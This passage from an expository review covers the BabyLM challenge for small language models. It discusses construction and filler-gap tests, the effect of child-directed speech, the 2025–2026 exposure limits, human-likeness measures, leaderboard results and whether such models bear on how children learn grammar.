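GPT-BERT's BLiMP score could reflect knowledge of grammar in general or mainly of the contrasts in the test. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested eight masked or hybrid models from the 2024 round on constructions, which are patterns that pair a form with a meaning. They hid words and measured how the models' predictions changed. They call these tests causal interventions, a term unrelated to causal language models.

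One test used sentences like "I was so happy that I cried," where "so" is essential because the happiness caused the crying. In "I was so happy that I saw you," "so" is optional. A model that has learned the difference should assign a higher probability to a hidden "so" in the first sentence. Another test used phrases like "day upon day," in which both nouns must be the same. For this test, the researchers kept only phrases that never occurred in the training text of GPT-BERT's Strict version.

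Chance level is 50 in the "so … that" and idiom rows. The other rows show the average probability, in percent, that a model assigned to the correct hidden word. RoBERTa, trained on far more text, is included for comparison.

| Test | GPT-BERT, Strict | GPT-BERT, Strict-Small | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so … that" against lookalikes | 93.5 | 85.2 | 99.4 |
| Repeated noun, as in "day upon day" | 81.3 | 17.7 | 94.4 |
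| "let" in "let alone" | 94.7 | 45.3 | 98.5 |
| "much" in "much less" | 62.3 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| Figurative against literal idioms | 55.3 | 41.7 | 69.2 |

The result for unseen noun phrases is strong evidence that the Strict model learned an abstract pattern rather than memorizing examples. The Strict-Small version and several other entries mostly failed that test.

The difference between "let alone" and "much less" shows how the training text matters. GPT-BERT's training text contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the uses of "much less" have the relevant meaning, as in "He can't walk, much less run." The rest are comparisons such as "She worked much less." Individual idioms are also rare, which probably explains the low scores on them.

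Across the eight models, results on these tests correlated with the average BabyLM score (mean r = 0.78). That supports using BabyLM scores as a rough guide to wider knowledge of language, although eight models are a small sample.

### Filler-gap dependencies

The results were weaker for filler-gap dependencies. In "What did she buy?", the filler "what" belongs to a gap after "buy," where the object would normally go. In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did not test GPT-BERT, but they tested BabbleGPT, trained on 100 million words, and ConcreteGPT, a 10-million-word entry whose training text moved from concrete to abstract language. They also trained two plain GPT-2 models on the BabyLM text and used the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, for comparison.

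Each item came in four versions:

- No filler, no gap: "I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise."
- Filler, no gap: "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise."
- No filler, gap: "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise."
- Filler, gap: "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise."

Only the first and last are acceptable. The researchers compared the versions by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, written S below:

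licensing score = [S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

A model that has learned the dependency should assign "a gazelle" a higher surprisal after "what," making the first bracket positive, and the missing object a lower one, making the second negative. For example, invented surprisals of 12, 8, 5 and 9, in the order of the formula, give a score of (12 − 8) − (5 − 9) = 8.

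The tests covered five sets of 20 items. Some included islands, which are parts of a sentence that a filler outside them, such as "what", cannot be linked to. For example, "What did he leave before she finished?" is not acceptable if "what" means the thing she finished.

On the licensing score, BabbleGPT learned the dependency for direct objects but not for objects of prepositions, and it did not learn that islands block gaps. ConcreteGPT showed a significant effect in only one set, where it also missed the island constraint. Both models did better on a simpler comparison of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. BabbleGPT passed four of the five sets and ConcreteGPT three, while the original GPT-2 passed all five.

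Chang and colleagues then added 100 sentences with the clauses that form one type of island, but the retrained models still did not fully learn the restriction. The researchers take this as support for the view that children have innate learning biases that the models lack. The experiment is too small to show that, because the added sentences raised the number of such clauses by only about 2% in the 10-million-word text, which already had 4,145, and by 0.5% in the larger text, which had 20,115. With 20 items per set, the tests could also miss small effects.

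*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) also found limited generalization, this time by changing a model's internal states. In a model trained on the 100-million-word corpus, what it had learned about gaps carried over well between sentences of the same type but much less between questions and sentences like "That book, she bought." The effects were weak or absent after 10 million tokens and became strong only after training on the full corpus, whereas children learn such patterns early.

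### Text addressed to children

The organizers increased the share of child-oriented text for 2024, but later research gives little reason to expect this to improve models' grammar. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained causal and masked models on adults' speech to children and on equal amounts of Wikipedia text. They used 4.3 million words in English, 2.3 million in French and 3.8 million in German, and trained each model three times.

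They tested the models on BLiMP, Zorro and CLAMS. Zorro is an English test similar to BLiMP, with a vocabulary that suits children's speech, and CLAMS tests subject-verb agreement in several languages. Word frequency can distort such comparisons, because a model may fail on a verb it has rarely seen even if it has learned the rule. So the researchers also built FIT-CLAMS, with common and rare words from each corpus. The table shows accuracy in percent for the causal models. The FIT-CLAMS rows use words selected from the speech to children.

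| Test | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61 | 61 |
| Zorro | 76 | 69 |
| CLAMS, English | 60 | 71 |
| CLAMS, French | 64 | 80 |
| CLAMS, German | 69 | 81 |
| FIT-CLAMS, English | 63 | 72 |
| FIT-CLAMS, French | 78 | 86 |
| FIT-CLAMS, German | 73 | 83 |

Training on speech to children helped only on Zorro, partly because 40% of the English sentences were questions, which Zorro also tests. For the masked models, this advantage disappeared (66 against 67). On agreement, training on Wikipedia worked better in all three languages, even with words chosen from the children's corpus. Padovani and colleagues suggest that the repetitive wording of speech to children lets a model rely more on memorization.

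Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, likewise found that children's input is not uniquely valuable for training. They suggest that children learn from so little because they have a better way of learning, not because they get better data. Any benefit of child-directed speech might be in learning word meaning rather than grammar, which *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) investigates for verbs. But these models learn from fixed text, whereas a child can respond to adults and get an answer, so speech to children may be more useful in conversation than as a transcript.

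## The 2025 and 2026 rounds: limited repetition, teacher feedback and likeness to humans

For the third round, in 2025, the organizers limited how many words a model could read in training, counting a word again each time the model reread it. They also added tests that compare models with people, and an Interaction track in which a model learns partly from a teacher model's feedback. The round drew 32 models, half as many as in 2024. In 2026 the organizers kept the limit, dropped the separate tracks for images and interaction, and opened a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

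### The limit on exposure

Since 2025, a Strict-Small model may be trained on at most 100 million words, counting repeats, and a model in any other track on at most 1 billion. These limits allow 10 epochs on a corpus of the full permitted size. In 2023, ELC-BERT had trained for more than 2,000 epochs in Strict-Small.

Charpentier and colleagues give two reasons for the limit. First, children may relive what they have heard, but not dozens or hundreds of times. Second, longer training had raised scores in 2024, which gave teams with more computing power a large advantage. Those teams still have some advantage, since they can build larger models and try more settings. The organizers chose not to limit computation, which is harder to count than words. Gul and colleagues add that, by some estimates, no entry uses more computation than a child's brain.

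The limit probably lowered grammar scores. When the organizers retrained GPT-BERT for 10 epochs as a baseline, the version that mostly predicts the next word scored 71.7 on BLiMP in Strict-Small and 79.3 in Strict, down from 81.2 and 86.1 in 2024 (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026, *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*). The training text and the mix of objectives also changed, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. Still, heavy repetition probably helped the earlier models get close to human scores.

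### Tests of likeness to humans

One new test uses reading times. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect, so a model with human-like expectations should give those words a higher surprisal. Long and rare words also slow readers down, and the test has to allow for that. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, explain how the 2026 version does so:

reading score = (R₁² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²)

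R₀² is the share of the variation in reading times that word length, frequency and similar factors explain, and R₁² is the share they explain together with the model's surprisal. If surprisal raises the share from 20% to 24%, the score is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, or 5 on a percentage scale, so even good models get low scores.

Two tests use invented words. People may prefer "veeded," "ved" or "vode" as the past tense of "veed," and "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity" as the noun form of "cormasive." The score is the correlation between the model's probabilities for these forms and people's preferences.

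The last test compares when models and children learn words. Teams have to save their model at set points in training, for example after every million words up to 10 million. The organizers use the fall in each word's surprisal between these points to estimate when the model learned it, then correlate these estimates with the ages at which children learn the same words. A model that learns words in roughly the opposite order to children gets a negative score.

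In 2023, Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow found that models with higher benchmark scores tended to fit human reading less well. The 2025 results only partly match this. Charpentier and colleagues found that models with higher language-task scores also tended to be more human-like, except in the Strict-Small track. But the language-task winners in Strict and Strict-Small were less human-like than every baseline in their track.

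### How the winning models learned

Simple-Diffusion, a masked diffusion model by Kosmopoulou and colleagues, won the language-task award in the Strict track. BERT is trained with a fixed share of the words hidden, usually 15%, while a masked diffusion model is trained with shares that vary from almost none to almost all. It therefore learns both to fill in a single word and to reconstruct a passage from a few remaining words. Simple-Diffusion also takes word frequency into account when it hides words.

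AMLM-Hard-Decay, by Edman and Fraser, won the language tasks in Strict-Small. Ordinary masked training hides words at random, so the model spends much of its training on words it can already predict. AMLM tracks which words the model predicts badly and hides those more often.

BLM, by Martins and colleagues, won the Interaction track. The student model reads the beginning of a story and writes a continuation, which a Llama model grades for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning then makes continuations with high grades more likely. The rules did not give student models access to the teacher's word probabilities, which ruled out the knowledge distillation used in Baby Llama.

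Two other models won the awards for human-likeness in the text tracks. CLASS-IT, which won in Strict, had extra training on following instructions. MoEP, which won in Strict-Small, sends different words through different parts of the network and did especially well on the age of word learning.

### The 2025 scores

The baselines below are the ones with the highest language-task score in each track, plus the most human-like baseline in Strict.

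| Track | Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| Strict | CLASS-IT | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT baseline, mostly masked | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT baseline, mostly causal | 60.2 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| Strict-Small | MoEP | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT baseline, mixed | 57.3 | 13.4 |
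| Interaction | BLM | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Interaction | SimPO baseline | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Multimodal | BitMar | 49.0 | −9.3 |
| Multimodal | Flamingo baseline | 55.8 | 4.1 |

In the Strict track, neither winner beat the best baseline, GPT-BERT. Simple-Diffusion scored 4.6 points lower than GPT-BERT on language tasks, and CLASS-IT scored 6.1 points lower on human-likeness.

AMLM leads Strict-Small by only one point, and its lead is uneven across tests. It scored far higher than the mostly causal GPT-BERT on entity tracking (44.2 against 34.6), a new test in which a model must work out what is in a box after several moves. It scored slightly lower on BLiMP and four points lower on the BLiMP supplement. Gülbahar and colleagues distrust the entity-tracking test because GPT-BERT did better on it with 10 million words of training text than with 100 million.

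The human-likeness scores look even less stable. Two variants of one method, AMLM-Hard and AMLM-Hard-Decay, differ by only 0.3 points on language tasks but by 18.3 on human-likeness. MoEP's lead over AMLM-Hard is much smaller than 18.3 points, so it is weak evidence that MoEP's design is more human-like.

BLM beat its baseline by 0.3 points on language tasks. The baseline also learned from a Llama teacher, but that teacher corrected its sentences instead of grading them. Plain GPT-2 scored 55.4 in the Strict track without a teacher, so feedback brought no visible benefit on these tasks. Feedback may help with other skills. Charpentier and colleagues describe an experiment in which Padovani, Bunzeck and others trained a model to prefer fitting replies in conversations between children and caregivers. The model became better at choosing replies, but its BLiMP and EWoK scores stayed the same.

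BitMar, the only entry with images, averaged 26.7 on the image tests, against 49.3 for Flamingo. The organizers had supplied the images already processed, and now suspect this held models back. A study in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) found that models trained on images and text did worse on text-only tests. Averaging their weights with those of a text-only model recovered some of the lost performance.

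More computation was associated with higher scores only in the Interaction track. The limit on exposure removed the most extreme training runs and left less variation to measure, so this result doesn't show that computing power has stopped mattering.

### Learning curves and conversation

The saved versions of each model show how its skills developed during training. BLiMP scores rose steadily as models read more. Scores on the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that models may at first memorize verbs or overuse a rule, and only later generalize properly. Entity tracking scores in the Strict track started high, fell and then recovered. How well models fit human reading times was not strongly related to the amount of training.

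Models can also learn things in a different order from children. In a study by Fiandra and colleagues, children consistently used "a" before "the," while models learned "the" first.

Askari and colleagues, who won one of the round's three prizes for outstanding papers, tested models' conversational skill. Their test compares replies that follow one of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims with replies that break it. Grice held that speakers are expected to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but still fell well short of children. The models had the most trouble judging whether a reply gave the right amount of information. BLiMP doesn't test conversational skill, so a model that comes close to adults on its grammar tests can still be far behind children in conversation.

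### New rules for 2026

Gul and colleagues merged the image and interaction tracks into Strict and Strict-Small because the merged tracks had attracted few entries and produced weak results. No image entry had beaten the baselines, and no Interaction entry had outperformed the models in Strict. The Interaction comparison was close, however. BLM averaged 37.6 across language tasks and human-likeness, more than either Strict winner, although a workshop model outside the competition reached 39.0.

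Teams may still use images or a teacher in the text tracks. Text that the teacher writes counts towards the word budget, and text that the student writes counts towards its exposure.

The new Multilingual track allows 100 million words in any mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Dutch is closely related to English and shares its alphabet, while Chinese differs in both respects, so the organizers can study how well knowledge carries over between similar and dissimilar languages. The text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection in 45 languages.

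Counting words fairly across these languages is difficult, partly because Chinese has no spaces between words. The organizers therefore compare how many bytes each language needs for the same content. Dutch needs 1.0516 times as many as English, and Chinese 0.9894 times as many. So 105 megabytes of Dutch or 99 megabytes of Chinese count as much as 100 megabytes of English.

### Leaderboard results in 2026

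The 2026 overall score is the plain average of nine tests. Only two of them, reading times and the age of word learning, measure human-likeness. The tests with invented words no longer count, so the 2025 and 2026 human-likeness scores are not comparable.

On 8 September 2026, the highest score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard was 42.25. Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University, built the model and carried out the literature research, experiments and analysis itself. The system rewrote passages more compactly and used the words it saved for more material. Late in training, it also hid nearby words that would give an answer away, so the model had to use information from further back in the text. The best model from another team scored 41.80. About two-thirds of the difference comes from the two human-likeness tests, although they make up only two-ninths of the score.

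The ten models that Yang and colleagues compared scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, they scored between 36 and 41, where random guessing would score 37.5.

World knowledge has also improved little in Strict. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its model had the highest EWoK score on that leaderboard in September 2026, at 59.5. GPT-BERT had scored 58.4 in 2024, although the newer model reached its score within the limit on exposure.

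The model Qwenfant ranked first in the Multilingual track at the time of submission. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that it scored 52.4 points, compared with 45.9 for the official baseline. They joined short texts into passages of 512 words, then had a larger language model shorten each passage to at most 200 words and translate the shortened version. They trained Qwenfant on the original, shortened and translated versions one after another, in varying order. The table shows how the average score rose on the tests that were public before the deadline.

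| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Official baseline | 38.9 |
| Edman and Fraser's starting model | 39.5 |
| With short texts joined | 45.8 |
| With shortened and translated text | 48.5 |
| With a model about four times as large | 49.3 |
| With single characters instead of word pieces | 50.2 |

More than half of the gain came from joining short texts, some of them a single word such as "Right." This helped only on tasks with further training, and on the tests without it, the English score fell from 57.8 to 55.4. The shortened and translated text has the same weakness as the GPT-4 stories of 2024, because a model with far more training wrote it.

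Other entrants' changes had little effect on the average score. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) reports scores between 45.4 and 46.3 for models whose training text was between a third and 70% English. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) mixed languages within documents, as bilingual children do within sentences. This raised their models' accuracy at matching English sentences with their Chinese translations from 5.5% to 61%. But their best training plan averaged 46.7 with mixing and 46.4 without it.

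### What the models can show about infant syntax

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, ask whether such models can settle an old dispute about how children learn grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because the sentences they hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet they still arrive at the right one. Some researchers believe that language models refute this argument, because the models learn grammar without such constraints.

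Bazin and colleagues reply that BabyLM results do not support the refutation. They compared published scores and found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level. The results are worst on the constructions at the center of the dispute. GPT-2 scored 65% on a minimal-pair test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. On questions, it was barely better than chance even after 50 million. To turn "The boy who is running can swim" into a question, a child learns to move "can," not the first auxiliary, "is." In another study, models trained on conversations with children failed to follow this kind of rule.

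This is a good argument against the claim that the models have already refuted Chomsky. But Bazin and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that innate constraints are necessary. The low scores on disputed constructions also come from GPT-2 and other simple designs. They report only BLiMP scores for GPT-BERT, the strongest model in their comparison.

Their other argument is less convincing. Models do about equally well when trained on speech to children and when trained on Wikipedia, and Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children must learn in different ways. But many of their comparisons are between models with different designs. It is also unclear how much speech to children matters for children. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults rarely talk to young children. Bazin and colleagues answer that everything a child hears is still speech, so the share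 of speech should affect a realistic model. This assumes children would learn syntax less well from other kinds of language, which researchers can hardly test.

### Do the methods help with more text?

The organizers hope that methods developed on small corpora will also improve large models (BabyLM, 2026). Experiments by Gülbahar and colleagues offer some support for this between 10 and 100 million words. Their recursive models pass text through the same layer 16 or 24 times, which adds computation but no parameters. At 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best standard model. At 100 million, the larger of two recursive models scored 63.9, against 63.5 for a standard model with three times as many parameters. The smaller one scored 61.9.

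Other methods help at one training set size but not the other. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* describes two models that learn during training how to split words into pieces. The masked model beat a matching model with fixed word pieces by 4.3 points at 100 million words (53.7 to 49.4), but the two were about equal at 10 million. The causal model had a small advantage at 10 million words that almost disappeared at 100 million.

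None of these experiments used more than 100 million words, and the successful masking methods may not help large models as much. Masking seems to help mainly with repeated text, and a model with trillions of words to learn from needs much less repetition.
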